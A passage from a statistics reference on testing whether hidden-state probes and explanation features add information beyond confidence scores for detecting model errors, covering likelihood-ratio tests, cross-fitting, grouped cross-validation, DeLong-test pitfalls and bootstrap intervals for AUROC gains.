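When there are only a few confidence levels, giving each level its own coefficient solves the problem. In the example above, the baseline would then match all three error rates, and adding C squared would not improve the fit. For a continuous score, a common choice is a spline, a curve made of polynomial pieces that join smoothly. A natural cubic spline with five joining points uses only four coefficients, which is a small number to estimate from thousands of predictions.

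A baseline that fits a flexible curve to one confidence score may still be too weak. Two images can both have a maximum probability of 0.50, while the second most likely class has a probability of 0.49 in one and 0.06 in the other. A feature that reflects this difference will improve on the maximum probability, even though the classifier's output already contained the information. For a classifier with ten classes, the baseline can include all ten probabilities, only nine of which can vary independently. A language model assigns probabilities to many thousands of tokens, so researchers have to choose summaries, such as the average log-probability of the answer and the entropy.

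The choice of detector for the baseline can decide whether a new feature appears to add enough to pass. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* tests a hidden-state probe on two Qwen3 models against a baseline that uses eleven features of the reasoning text. To pass, the probe had to beat the baseline's AUROC by at least 0.05. With gradient-boosted trees, which can fit curves and interactions, the baseline reached 0.778 on the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.773 on the 8-billion-parameter model. The probe led by 0.035 and 0.036, so it failed on both. A logistic regression on the same eleven features reached 0.755 and 0.738. Against that baseline, the probe would have led by 0.059 and 0.071 and passed on both models.

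Both detectors in a nested comparison should be the same type of model. If a boosted-tree detector that uses confidence and explanation features beats a logistic regression that uses only confidence, the gain could come from the trees rather than the explanation features.

### When X has thousands of dimensions

Hidden states and attribution maps have far more dimensions than the flag in the worked example. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 5,376 activations per answer from Google's open language model Gemma 3 27B. One of their analyses had only 856 answers. With more coefficients than examples, an ordinary logistic regression can almost always fit every outcome perfectly, even if the activations are random noise.

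The chi-squared test is useless here because it would never reject the null hypothesis, however informative the activations were. A perfect fit has a log loss of zero, so Λ cannot exceed 2nL<sub>C</sub>. About a third of the 856 outcomes were positive, which puts this ceiling near 1,090. The chi-squared distribution with 5,376 degrees of freedom has a mean of 5,376, far above that ceiling.

The standard likelihood ratio test becomes unreliable well before the features outnumber the examples. *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression* (2017) analyses models where the number of features is a fixed share of the number of examples, below one half. Even the test of a single coefficient then follows a rescaled chi-squared distribution, so the standard tables give the wrong p-value. In Kumaran and colleagues' largest analysis, with 7,223 answers, the ratio of features to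 answers was 0.74.

Researchers usually prevent perfect fits by regularisation, which penalises large coefficients. An L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. The penalty also invalidates the chi-squared distribution, because the regression no longer maximises the likelihood and each coefficient has less freedom to fit noise. This may have affected Kumaran and colleagues' check of whether the wording of questions and answers could explain their results. They added 202 text features to a baseline and got a p-value of 1.0 for all three outcomes they tested. In a valid test, useless features produce p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Three values of 1.0 are therefore more likely to come from the wrong reference distribution than from unusually useless features.

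An alternative is to compare log loss on held-out data. Five-fold cross-validation, for example, splits the examples into five folds, trains both detectors on four, computes their log loss on the fifth, and repeats until every example has been held out once. The average difference in loss estimates how much X helps a detector of this type, and a later section relates it to conditional mutual information. Useless features no longer look helpful; in an unpenalised regression, d useless coefficients improve the average log loss by about d/2n on the training data but worsen it by about the same amount on new data.

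The other option is to compress X into a single number. A probe turns the thousands of activations into one error score, and the second regression uses C and this score. The test then has one degree of freedom, but the probe must not score examples it was trained on.

### Scoring examples with a probe that has not seen them

Medical researchers faced this problem with gene data. Höfling and Tibshirani (2008), in *A study of pre-validation*, reanalysed measurements of 4,918 genes from 78 women with breast cancer, 34 of whom had a poor prognosis. They asked whether a gene-based score improved on six clinical predictors such as tumour size and age. In error detection, the clinical predictors correspond to the confidence score C and the genes to the explanation features X.

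They first derived a score from all 78 patients and tested it on the same patients. A rule based on the 70 genes most correlated with prognosis gave Λ = 25.0, and a penalised logistic regression gave Λ = 39.3. Both values appear highly significant on one degree of freedom. They then used out-of-fold scores from ten folds, so that each patient's score came from a rule derived without her data. Λ fell to 5.0 for the 70-gene rule (p = 0.025) and 1.2 for the regression (p = 0.27), which showed that most of the genes' apparent contribution had come from overfitting.

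Statisticians call this method pre-validation in medicine and cross-fitting in some other fields. Unlike a plain split into training and test data, it gives every example a score, so the final regression can use all of them. The result depends on how the examples are assigned to folds, so the procedure is worth repeating with different folds. When Höfling and Tibshirani did this 100 times for the 70-gene rule, the ordinary one-sided test gave a p-value below 0.05 in 66 runs.

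Every step that uses the outcomes, including feature selection, has to use only the training folds. Höfling and Tibshirani selected the 70 genes again for each fold. If they had selected them once from all 78 patients, the held-out patients would have influenced which genes the rule used. The same applies to the choice of layer, token position and penalty strength for a hidden-state probe. Researchers can make these choices with a second round of cross-validation within the training folds.

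Choosing among candidates by their held-out scores can inflate later results, especially when the dataset is small and there are many different candidates. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* selects its layers by AUROC on held-out reasoning traces. The best layer of the 4B model scored 0.726, and its confidence interval overlapped those of most neighbouring layers. Because these layers were nearly equal, choosing the best one probably inflated the later results very little.

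### Combining a probe with confidence

Stacking means training a second detector on the outputs of others, such as a logistic regression that combines confidence with a probe score. To measure its performance on new data, the whole procedure has to run inside an outer round of cross-validation. For each outer fold:

1. Set the fold aside as test data.
2. Split the remaining examples into inner folds, and use them to give each of these examples an out-of-fold probe score.
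3. Fit the regression that combines C with these scores.
4. Retrain the probe on all the remaining examples, and use it to score the test data.
5. Apply the regression from step 3 to the test data.

With five outer and five inner folds, this requires training the probe 30 times, which is usually affordable for a linear probe.

Skipping the inner folds makes the regression give the probe's scores too much weight and confidence too little. A probe with thousands of inputs separates its own training examples almost perfectly, so its scores on those examples are more accurate than its scores on new data. On new data, the combined model can therefore do worse than confidence alone.

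A subtler mistake is to compute one set of out-of-fold scores for the whole dataset and then cross-validate only the regression. The scores used to fit the regression then come from probes trained partly on the outer test examples, even though no probe scored its own training examples. This leak is usually much smaller than the first one.

### Keeping related examples in the same fold

Ordinary cross-validation assumes that examples are independent, which is false when a language model answers each question several times or several questions concern the same document. A probe can then learn that a particular question is hard and recognise it in the test fold. The solution is to keep all examples from the same question or document in one fold, and to resample whole questions or documents when computing confidence intervals.

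*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* measures how much the training and validation sets overlap without this precaution. The dataset has 35,854 mathematics problems, nearly all with four reasoning traces (attempts by the model) each. When the researchers put a random 70% of the traces in the training set, 97.6% of the validation traces came from a problem that was also in the training set. About 97.3% would be expected, because the chance that a problem's other three traces are all in the validation set too is 0.3³, or 2.7%. The researchers then repeated the training with all traces from each problem on the same side of the split.

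They also compared two kinds of wrong answer, which they told apart by restarting the model from various points in each failed trace. Some traces could still have reached the right answer from every point tested, while others became unrecoverable partway through. They measured how much more often the probe missed the unrecoverable failures than the recoverable ones, controlling for trace length, problem difficulty and two other variables. They would count a difference of more than 0.08 as a real effect.

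| Result | Split by trace | Split by problem |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for errors, 4B model | 0.817 | 0.814 |
| AUROC for errors, 8B model | 0.817 | 0.809 |
| Difference in miss rates, 4B model | 0.085 | 0.037 |
| Difference in miss rates, 8B model | 0.119 | 0.125 |

The AUROC changed by less than 0.01, but the difference in miss rates on the 4B model more than halved and fell below the threshold of 0.08. A researcher who checked only the AUROC would have concluded that the leak was harmless. The size of the distortion is uncertain because the 8B result barely moved and the confidence intervals for the two 4B results overlap slightly. Many incremental gains from explanation features are smaller than 0.01, so a leak that changes the AUROC by this much could hide or create them.

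Grouping does not remove chance variation in the results. Another experiment in the same study tested a classifier for distinguishing problems that the model could never solve from problems where it went wrong partway. The researchers compared the classifier with the best of twelve baselines in six repetitions, using the same folds for all of them. On the 4B model, its lead in AUROC ranged from 0.036 to 0.056 and met the required margin of 0.05 in three of the six repetitions.

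### A worked study on Gemma 3 27B

Kumaran and colleagues used nested regressions to test whether a language model's activations contain information about its answers that is not in its stated confidence. The model, Gemma, answered 7,227 trivia questions and rated its confidence in each answer on a ten-step scale. The researchers then showed it the question and its answer again, asked it to verify the answer with Y or N, and asked for a second answer. Accuracy was 75.5% on the first attempt and 79.2% on the second.

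They read the activations at the line break right after the answer, before the instruction to verify it. In Gemma, a token's activations do not depend on later text, so these activations contained no information from the instruction or the Y/N response. They trained L2-penalised logistic regressions with five-fold cross-validation and used each answer's out-of-fold score. Ordinary folds were sufficient because each question appeared only once.

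The nested regressions first compared two confidence scores. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens predicted the Y/N response with an AUROC of 0.668, and adding stated confidence raised this to 0.832 (Λ = 839). For wrong first answers, log-probability did not significantly improve a regression that already included stated confidence (Λ = 0.37, p = 0.54). A study that used only log-probability as C would have had a much weaker baseline.

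They then added the probe score to baselines that combined several measures of the model's behaviour:

| Outcome | Answers included | Baseline AUROC | With probe score | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y/N response | All 7,223 | 0.908 | 0.983 | 1,100 |
| Whether the answer changes | 1,764 wrong first answers | 0.901 | 0.931 | 238 |
| Whether the second answer is correct | 856 wrong first answers that changed | 0.475 | 0.605 | 9.5 |

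In a further test, they added to the baseline a measure of how well the model knew each fact, which was the share of 20 sampled answers that matched the reference answer. The baseline also contained stated confidence, log-probability and the Y/N response. Adding the probe score raised the AUROC from 0.919 to 0.958 for answer change (Λ = 101.7) and from 0.915 to 0.934 for the correctness of the second answer (Λ = 99.0). This baseline is demanding in one respect, because computing the share of matching answers requires already knowing the right answer.

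The baseline is also weak because it uses the Y/N response, which is a coarse version of the log-probability difference between Y and N. That difference was the best single predictor of answer change among the wrong answers. The probe score had a correlation of 0.91 with it, so part of the gain from 0.919 to 0.958 may come from restoring detail lost in the Y/N response. This probably doesn't explain the whole gain, since the baseline for answer change in the table did include the log-probability difference and the probe score still improved it.

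The larger limitation for error detection is that none of these outcomes is E, an error in the first answer. In the regression for the Y/N response, the baseline included the correctness of the first answer as an input. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the activations contain more information about the model's accuracy than its stated confidence does, but their probe predicted whether the model would endorse its answer. The model rejected only 32% of its wrong answers, along with 2% of its correct ones. A detector that reproduced these Y/N responses perfectly would therefore have an AUROC of only 0.65 for first-answer errors, compared with 0.74 for stated confidence and 0.76 for log-probability.

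The activations may well improve the prediction of first-answer errors, since the probe score had a correlation of 0.46 with first-answer correctness. To establish a gain, the researchers would have to regress first-answer errors on the two confidence scores, with and without the score from a probe trained to predict those errors. They do not report this comparison.

### Can the test treat a learned score as a fixed input?

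The likelihood-ratio test assumes that nobody used the outcomes to construct X. A probe trained on separate data meets this condition, and a probe tested on its own training data violates it. Out-of-fold scores fall in between because an example's outcome doesn't influence its own score but does help train the probes that score other examples.

In an extreme case, a "probe" with no inputs scores each of the 1,000 predictions in the worked example by the error rate among the other 999. Since 220 of the predictions are wrong, every error gets a score of 219/999, or 0.2192, and every correct prediction gets 220/999, or 0.2202. The scores separate errors from correct predictions perfectly, but in the wrong direction. The effect is weaker with five or ten folds, though it may help explain why one of Kumaran and colleagues' baselines had an AUROC below 0.5. Höfling and Tibshirani recommend a one-sided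 test, which counts the score as informative only if its coefficient is positive.

This does not fully solve the problem. For the simplest case, a linear regression with p features and no other predictors, Höfling and Tibshirani worked out how the test statistic behaves when the features are useless. The statistic t is the score's coefficient divided by its standard error, and in large samples it follows the distribution of

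$$t = \frac{W - p}{\sqrt{W}}$$

where W is a chi-squared variable with p degrees of freedom. The usual test assumes a standard normal distribution instead. From this formula, a one-sided test that should reject a true null hypothesis 5% of the time does so 3.4% of the time with one feature and 8.1% with ten. As p grows, t approaches a normal distribution with a variance of 2 instead of 1, and the rejection rate approaches 12%.

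For one added coefficient, Λ is roughly t squared, so a variance of 2 would make Λ about twice as large as it should be. As a rough check, halving Kumaran and colleagues' values of 101.7 and 99.0 leaves about 50 for each, which is still very strong evidence. Halving the 9.5 for successful corrections would raise its p-value from 0.002 to about 0.03. The formula does not strictly apply to a penalised logistic probe with 5,376 inputs, so the true correction could be smaller or larger. The first two values may need less correction, because that probe score appears to come from a probe trained to predict the Y/N response rather than the outcomes being tested.

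Höfling and Tibshirani proposed a permutation test, which repeats the analysis many times on shuffled data to see what values arise by chance. The test had the correct error rate in their simulations, but it is slow because every repetition requires a full cross-validation. *A Selective Approach to Internal Inference* (2015) notes that the applied studies it examined still used the ordinary test.

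Permutation has a more serious problem in error detection, where explanation features are often strongly correlated with confidence. *Pre-validation Revisited* (Shang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test can fail if the two sets of predictors are correlated. Shuffling X between examples breaks its link with C as well as with E, so the shuffled data represent a case in which X is unrelated to both, whereas the null hypothesis is only that X adds nothing to C. For probes fitted by least squares, with or without an L2 penalty, Shang and colleagues derive a distribution that allows for the correlation. For other probes, they propose a bootstrap that reruns both stages on resampled data.

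Another option is to simulate the null hypothesis by keeping every C and X fixed, drawing new values of E from the confidence-only detector's error probabilities, and rerunning the whole analysis, including the training of the probe. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how large Λ becomes when X adds nothing but remains correlated with C. The confidence-only detector must be flexible enough to give accurate probabilities, or the simulated outcomes will be wrong.

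With enough data, it is simpler to train the probe on half of the examples and run the likelihood-ratio test on the other half. Höfling and Tibshirani had good reason not to do this, since they were working with only 78 patients. Kumaran and colleagues had 7,227 questions, so they could have split the data for most of their comparisons. The ordinary chi-squared distribution would then have applied to the score.

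## Estimating and testing a gain in AUROC

The likelihood-ratio test can show that explanation features add information, but it doesn't show how much better they make a detector at picking out errors. Incremental AUROC measures this directly:

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{CX} - \text{AUROC}_{C}$$

In case B of the worked example, the combined detector ranks the four groups by error rate: flagged low-confidence predictions (45%), flagged high-confidence ones (25%), unflagged low-confidence ones (20%) and unflagged high-confidence ones (6.25%). Of the 171,600 pairs of one error and one correct prediction, this order ranks 109,596 correctly and leaves 42,568 tied. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (109,596 + 21,284) / 171,600, or 0.763. Confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.710, so the gain is 0.053.

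About 95% of this gain comes from breaking ties between predictions with the same confidence level. A baseline that used the model's full probability could already break many of these ties, so the flag would add less.

### Why the true gain cannot be negative

Suppose a reviewer can accept false alarms on 10% of the correct predictions and wants to catch as many errors as possible. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best rule is to flag the predictions with the highest probability of error given the available inputs. A reviewer with both C and X can ignore X and use any rule based on C alone, so the best rule with both inputs catches at least as many errors as the best rule with C. Since this is true at every false-alarm rate, the ideal ROC curve for both inputs never falls below the ideal curve for C, and its AUROC is at least as high.

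Kerr (2023), in *Evaluation of Biomarkers and Risk Models*, describes a stronger result that Pepe and colleagues proved in 2013. The two ideal areas are equal only if X does not change the probability of error once C is known. A true gain of zero is therefore the same null hypothesis as in the first section of this reference.

Estimated gains can still be negative. For example, Kalita and Singh report a loss of 0.001 from adding confidence deviation. This could come from fitting a useless feature to limited data, or from chance, which can make even a useful feature look harmful in a small test set.

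### The DeLong test

The usual way to test a difference between two AUROCs is a method that DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson published in 1988. Both detectors score the same predictions, so their AUROCs tend to rise and fall together from sample to sample. The method takes this into account as follows:

1. For each error, find the share of correct predictions that it outranks, counting ties as half. Do this for both detectors and take the difference, a.
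2. For each correct prediction, find the share of errors that outrank it. Again take the difference between the detectors, b.
3. Compute the variances of these differences, s<sub>a</sub>² and s<sub>b</sub>², and combine them:

$$z = \frac{\hat\Delta}{\sqrt{s_a^2/n_1 + s_b^2/n_0}}$$

Here n<sub>1</sub> is the number of errors and n<sub>0</sub> the number of correct predictions. If the true difference is zero, z should approximately follow a standard normal distribution.

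If both rankings in case B had been fixed before the 1,000 predictions were collected, the standard error of the gain would be 0.011, which gives z = 4.8 and a 95% confidence interval of 0.031 to 0.075. If each detector had instead scored a separate sample of 1,000, the standard error would more than double, to 0.024.

### Why the test fails for fitted nested models

In medicine, researchers often fit both models and compare their AUROCs on the same patients. Vickers and colleagues noticed that, oddly, a predictor could be significant in the regression when the difference in AUROC was not. In one study of heart disease, the blood marker interleukin 6 was a significant predictor after adjustment for the standard risk factors (p = 0.03), but the researchers reported the rise in AUROC from 0.773 to 0.783 as not significant. In a study of prostate cancer, body mass index had a p-value of 0.001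 in the regression and 0.6 in the comparison of AUROCs.

Seshan, Gonen and Begg (2011), in *Comparing ROC Curves Derived From Regression Models*, trace the problem to two assumptions that fitted models violate. DeLong's method assumes that a useless marker is as likely to lower the AUROC as to raise it. But fitting a regression sets the sign of the marker's coefficient to match the data, so the coefficient is usually positive if the marker happens to be higher among patients with the disease and negative if it happens to be lower. Either sign tends to raise the AUROC on those same patients, which biases the estimated gain upward.

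The method also assumes that each patient's scores are independent of other patients' scores, but fitted scores all depend on the same estimated coefficients. In one set of simulations, Seshan and colleagues found correlations of 0.35 to 0.50 between different patients' scores, and they attribute the method's incorrect variance estimate to these correlations.

A more basic difficulty arises when the marker is useless. As the sample grows, its coefficient approaches zero and the two models rank the examples almost identically. *Misuse of DeLong test to compare AUCs for nested models* (Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino, 2012) shows that the difference in AUROC then no longer follows a normal distribution. As a function of the coefficients, the AUROC is flat near its maximum, so an error of about 1/√n in the coefficients changes it by only about 1/n. With 10,000 examples, these are 0.01 and 0.0001.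 DeLong's method is meant for differences that vary on the 1/√n scale.

These problems make the test far too cautious, despite the upward bias. In a simulation with 500 patients and a useless marker, z had a mean of 0.353 instead of 0 and a variance of 0.232 instead of 1. The usual cutoff of 1.96 was therefore more than three standard deviations above the mean. Across the simulations by Seshan and colleagues, the test typically rejected the null hypothesis in about one in 5,000 datasets, instead of the intended one in 20.

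### How much power the test loses

Vickers and colleagues simulated datasets of 500 patients, each with an established marker and a new one. Each marker had a normal distribution whose mean was up to 0.3 standard deviations higher in patients with the disease. When the new marker was useless, the likelihood-ratio test rejected the null hypothesis in about 5% of datasets, as it should, and the DeLong test did so in at most 0.6%. When both markers had a difference of 0.3 and were uncorrelated, the rejection rates were 91% and 36%. Lowering the sample size or the share of patients with the disease reduced the power of all the tests, but the DeLong test's power remained much lower than the others'.

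Seshan and colleagues repeated these simulations and added a permutation test, described below. The table gives their results for 500 patients and uncorrelated markers, with a difference of 0.3 for the established marker. The true gains can be calculated from the normal distributions used in the simulation. The Wald test divides the new marker's coefficient by its standard error, and in large samples it agrees with the likelihood-ratio test.

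| Difference in means, new marker | True gain in AUROC | Wald test rejects | DeLong test rejects | Permutation test rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6% | 0% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 18% | 1% | 18% |
| 0.2 | 0.017 | 60% | 11% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 0.034 | 91% | 39% | 88% |

The permutation test uses the same z statistic as the DeLong test but compares it with a different reference distribution. It splits X into the part that a linear regression on C predicts and the part left over. It then shuffles only the leftover part between examples, adds the two parts back together, refits both models and recomputes z. Repeating this many times gives the distribution of z when X adds nothing. This method preserves the correlation between X and C, which ordinary shuffling breaks (see the previous section).

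A linear split may not be enough for explanation features. Label stability, for example, is close to 1 for nearly all confident predictions but varies widely among uncertain ones. Shuffling the leftover part would give some confident predictions large deviations that never occur in real data. Shuffling only among predictions with similar confidence would avoid this.

The permutation test has no clear advantage over the Wald test, so Seshan and colleagues recommend the simpler Wald test. Saha-Chaudhuri, Cheung and Katki likewise found that a permutation test of the AUROC gain performed about as well as likelihood-ratio and Wald tests in small to moderate samples (*A Permutation Test Approach to Provide Exact Inference for Incremental Gain*).

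Some researchers still use the DeLong test on fitted models. *Association between the perivascular fat attenuation index*, a study of narrowed heart arteries, compared a fitted combination of markers with its best single component in the same 160 patients. The AUROCs were 0.915 and 0.902 (p = 0.020). A significant result is less suspect than a non-significant one would be, because the test rarely rejects a true null hypothesis. But the estimated gain of 0.013 is probably too high, because the researchers fitted the model and measured the gain on the same patients.

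### The correct distribution and a better interval

Heller, Seshan and colleagues (2017), in *Inference For The Difference In The Area Under The ROC Curve*, worked out what the estimated gain looks like when q new features are all useless. In large samples,

$$2n\hat\Delta \;\sim\; \sum_{j=1}^{q} \lambda_j\, \chi^2_{1,j}$$

Each term is an independent chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom. The weights λ<sub>j</sub> depend on how sharply the AUROC falls away from its maximum and on how precisely the data determine the new coefficients. If every weight were 1, the sum would have the same distribution as the likelihood-ratio statistic. Because the left side is multiplied by n, the gain from useless features shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

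The formula applies to models whose coefficients maximise the AUROC, but logistic regression maximises the likelihood. Michael, in *Inference on the Difference of AUCs Based on Fitted Values*, derives a more general distribution that covers logistic regression. This distribution is harder to estimate because it also depends on how errors in the coefficients relate to errors in the AUROC itself.

In simulations with 500 patients, Heller and colleagues' test rejected a true null hypothesis 3.9% to 5.6% of the time. It was slightly less powerful than the Wald test. When the baseline AUROC was 0.70 and the markers were uncorrelated, it detected a true gain of 0.01 in 68% of datasets, compared with 73% for the Wald test.

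Heller and colleagues' confidence interval is more useful, since the Wald test does not provide one for the AUROC gain. When the true gain is small but not zero, its estimate approaches a normal distribution slowly as the sample grows. Larger estimates also tend to have larger estimated variances, which distorts the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side. Heller and colleagues reduce this distortion by computing the interval for √Δ and squaring its endpoints. With a true gain of 0.005 and a baseline of 0.70, the usual 95% interval contained the true gain in only 86% of datasets, while the square-root interval contained it in 96%. With a gain of 0.05, the two performed almost equally well. Many gains from explanation features are small enough that the usual interval performs badly.

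In an application to 206 patients with growths in the pancreas, adding recent weight loss to three established signs of high risk raised the AUROC from 0.794 to 0.813. The test gave a p-value of 0.001, but the confidence interval for the gain ran from 0.0008 to 0.052. Weight loss therefore very likely adds information, though perhaps too little to change decisions about surgery.

### Were the simulations fair to AUROC?

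Chen, Samuelson, Gallas and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, disputed the conclusion that comparing AUROCs is a poor way to test a marker. DeLong's method applies to two fixed models and a test set that neither has seen. Vickers and colleagues refitted their models for every simulated dataset and tested them on the same data they had used for fitting. Their results are therefore evidence against this misuse of DeLong's method, and Chen and colleagues thought it wrong to blame AUROC in general.

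To support this, they simulated 15 existing markers and one new one, drawing 20,000 datasets for each sample size. They tested the ideal AUROCs with an F test, which is exact when the markers follow normal distributions with the same covariances in both groups of patients. The F test rejected a true null hypothesis 5% of the time at every sample size, while the likelihood-ratio and Wald tests rejected it too often in small samples. All three had similar power. In a separate simulation of two fixed models with equal AUROCs, the DeLong test also had close to the correct error rate.

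The objection to the wording is fair, but it changes little for error detection, because the F test needs normally distributed features and label stability computed from six altered images can take only seven values. Both sides agree that nobody should apply the DeLong test to nested models on their own training data, but they disagree about whether a separate test set solves the problem.

### Frozen detectors on independent test data

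Seshan and colleagues simulated this case too. They fitted both models on one sample, froze them and compared them on another with the DeLong test. With a useless new marker and an established marker that had some value, the results depended on the size of the training set:

| Training patients | Test patients | Test rejects, uncorrelated markers | Test rejects, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
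| 250 | 250 | 7% | 6% |
| 500 | 500 | 9% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 250 | 3% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 3% | 2% |

These rates are much closer to 5%, but Seshan and colleagues still call the test invalid. A frozen model that gives some weight to a useless marker ranks patients by the established marker plus noise, so its true AUROC is lower than the smaller model's. In their setup with 500 training patients, a typical error in the coefficient would lower the AUROC from 0.584 to about 0.581. With a large enough test set, the test would detect this difference.

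Chen and colleagues accept that the hypotheses differ but see no flaw in the test. It compares two particular trained models, which is what matters to someone choosing between them. A likelihood-ratio test concerns what the features could contribute with unlimited training data.

If the frozen combined detector is reliably better on new data, the explanation features X must contain information that the confidence-only detector did not use. As before, the confidence-only detector needs a flexible form and all the available confidence scores, or the gain may come from correcting its mistakes. If the combined detector is no better or is worse, X may still contain information that there was too little training data to exploit. This is especially likely for a hidden-state probe with thousands of inputs.

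Out-of-fold scores don't count as scores from frozen detectors, because each fold has its own detector and the training sets overlap. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 210 studies that compared models by cross-validation and described their tests clearly. In 204 of them (97%), the test didn't account for the dependence between folds.

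Repeating cross-validation can make the DeLong test give more false positives, because repetition adds scores but no new examples, and the test counts the extra scores as new evidence. In one experiment, researchers made two copies of a dataset and independently shuffled the labels of the same share of examples in each. Models trained on the two copies are equally good on average, so a valid test should find a significant difference about 5% of the time. On data about forest cover, the DeLong test found one 21% of the time with one run of ten-fold cross-validation and 77% of the time with 30 runs.

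Zeng and colleagues did not simulate nested models, so the 21% may not apply to incremental AUROC, but their result is still a reason to avoid the DeLong test on out-of-fold scores. They propose SHARP, a modified form of cross-validation that produces pairs of independent results so that researchers can estimate the dependence instead of assuming there is none. In their own benchmark of 13 tests, SHARP gave the best overall balance of false positives, power and interval accuracy.

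### A procedure for error detection

These studies support using one test for added information and an interval for the size of the gain. Vickers and colleagues warn against requiring both a significant coefficient and a significant difference in AUROC, because this tests the same hypothesis twice and misses more real improvements. With enough data, the analysis can run as follows:

1. Divide the questions, documents or other groups into a training set and a test set.
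2. Train the probe, the confidence-only detector and the combined detector on the training set, then freeze them.
3. On the test set, use a likelihood-ratio or permutation test to check whether the frozen probe score adds information to C.
4. Compute both AUROCs on the test set, and report the gain with a 95% interval from a grouped bootstrap.

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data with replacement. A grouped bootstrap draws whole questions or documents and keeps all the predictions for each one. For every draw, it computes the difference between the two detectors' AUROCs on the same predictions. After 2,000 draws, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. As in the DeLong test, using the same predictions for both detectors accounts for the correlation between their AUROCs. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction (2026)*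 uses a paired bootstrap of this kind for measures that DeLong's method does not cover, such as recall.

When predictions are related, resampling them individually makes the interval too narrow. Suppose the 1,000 predictions in case B came from 500 questions, each answered twice with identical results. The second answers add no information, so the true standard error of the gain is 0.016 instead of 0.011, and the interval widens from 0.031–0.075 to 0.022–0.084. *Evaluation of Risk Prediction with Hierarchical Data* (Bay, Glynn and colleagues, 2023) addresses the same problem in medicine, where a dataset may contain two eyes from one person and several people from one family.

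Another solution is to keep one example per group. *Diagnostic performance and interobserver agreement of O-RADS US v2022*, a study of ovarian masses, did this as a check because 12 patients had masses on both sides. This works when few groups have more than one example, but it would discard three-quarters of a dataset with four answers per question.

The standard likelihood-ratio test in step 3 also treats related predictions as independent. A simple fix is a Wald test that uses the grouped-bootstrap standard error of the probe's coefficient. A permutation test must also account for the groups.

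Demler and colleagues suggest estimating the gain only if the association is significant. It is better to report the interval for the gain either way. Overestimates are more likely to pass the test, so reporting only significant results would make published gains too large on average. An interval of −0.002 to 0.003 would also rule out a gain large enough to matter in most applications.

### What the interval includes

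The interval in step 4 shows how much the gain between two frozen detectors might change with a different test set from the same source. A team needs this if it plans to deploy exactly those detectors. The interval doesn't show how much the gain would change if someone retrained the probe on other data. Chen and colleagues advise that a retrained model needs a new test set.

A claim about a type of feature, such as "adding hidden states to token probabilities raises AUROC by 0.02", needs a confidence interval that includes the variation from refitting. One way to get it is to draw groups with replacement from both the training and test sets, retrain the probe and both detectors on the training sample, and compute the gain on the test sample. Repeating this a few hundred times captures the variation from both sets.

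A resampled training set contains about 63% of the original groups, some of them several times, so a large probe will overfit more than usual and the average gain may be too low. If training involves cross-validation, all copies of a group must stay in the same fold, or the probe will score examples it was trained on.

Neither interval is valid if the detectors were trained on the test data. Chen and colleagues note that Pepe and colleagues got unsatisfactory results when they tried bootstrap methods for models tested on their own training data.

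### Why a strong baseline leaves less to gain

Kerr points out that people often call the AUROC insensitive when a favourite marker disappoints, although it is simply hard to improve on a model that already predicts fairly well. A calculation shows how large this effect is. Suppose that C and X both have normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, that errors have higher average values of each, and that C and X are unrelated among errors and among correct predictions. If Φ is the standard normal distribution function and d<sub>C</sub> and d<sub>X</sub> are the differences in means, then

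$$\text{AUROC}_{CX} = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d_C^2 + d_X^2}{2}}\right)$$

Take a feature with d<sub>X</sub> = 0.5, which has an AUROC of 0.638 by itself. Its gain depends on the baseline:

| AUROC of C alone | AUROC of C and X | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.668 | 0.068 |
| 0.70 | 0.736 | 0.036 |
| 0.80 | 0.819 | 0.019 |
| 0.90 | 0.908 | 0.008 |
| 0.95 | 0.954 | 0.004 |

The feature is equally informative in every row, since an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of an error by 1.65, whatever the confidence. The gains are small in the lower rows because a strong baseline already ranks most pairs correctly by a wide margin, and a modest feature can reorder only pairs with close scores. Small gains therefore don't mean that the feature repeats the confidence score. Checking whether it does requires a test of added information, such as the likelihood-ratio test. In Vickers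 and colleagues' simulations, the strength of the baseline had little effect on that test's power.

A fixed minimum gain is therefore much harder to reach over a high baseline than a low one. The study of hidden-state probes on Qwen3 models, described in the previous section, required an improvement of 0.05 over baselines of about 0.77. Under the assumptions above, an added feature would need an AUROC of about 0.71 by itself to produce that gain. Over a baseline of 0.95, the same gain would require the combined detector to be perfect. Li and colleagues' baseline of 0.989 for invented identifiers left room for a gain of at most 0.011.

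Heller, Seshan and colleagues (2015), in *Inferential Methods to Assess the Difference in the Area Under the Curve*, suggest setting a lower minimum gain when the baseline is stronger. They also show how to test whether a gain exceeds that minimum rather than just zero. The choice of minimum still depends on what the detector is for, and AUROC is hard to translate into practical benefit. Measures of selective prediction such as AUGRC, covered in the next section, relate more directly to the number of errors a user would avoid.

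### Net reclassification can reward exaggeration

Dissatisfaction with small AUROC gains led medical researchers to propose the net reclassification index (NRI) in 2008. In its category-free form, it counts how often the new detector raises or lowers the estimated probability of error:

$$\text{NRI} = P(\text{up} \mid E{=}1) - P(\text{down} \mid E{=}1) + P(\text{down} \mid E{=}0) - P(\text{up} \mid E{=}0)$$

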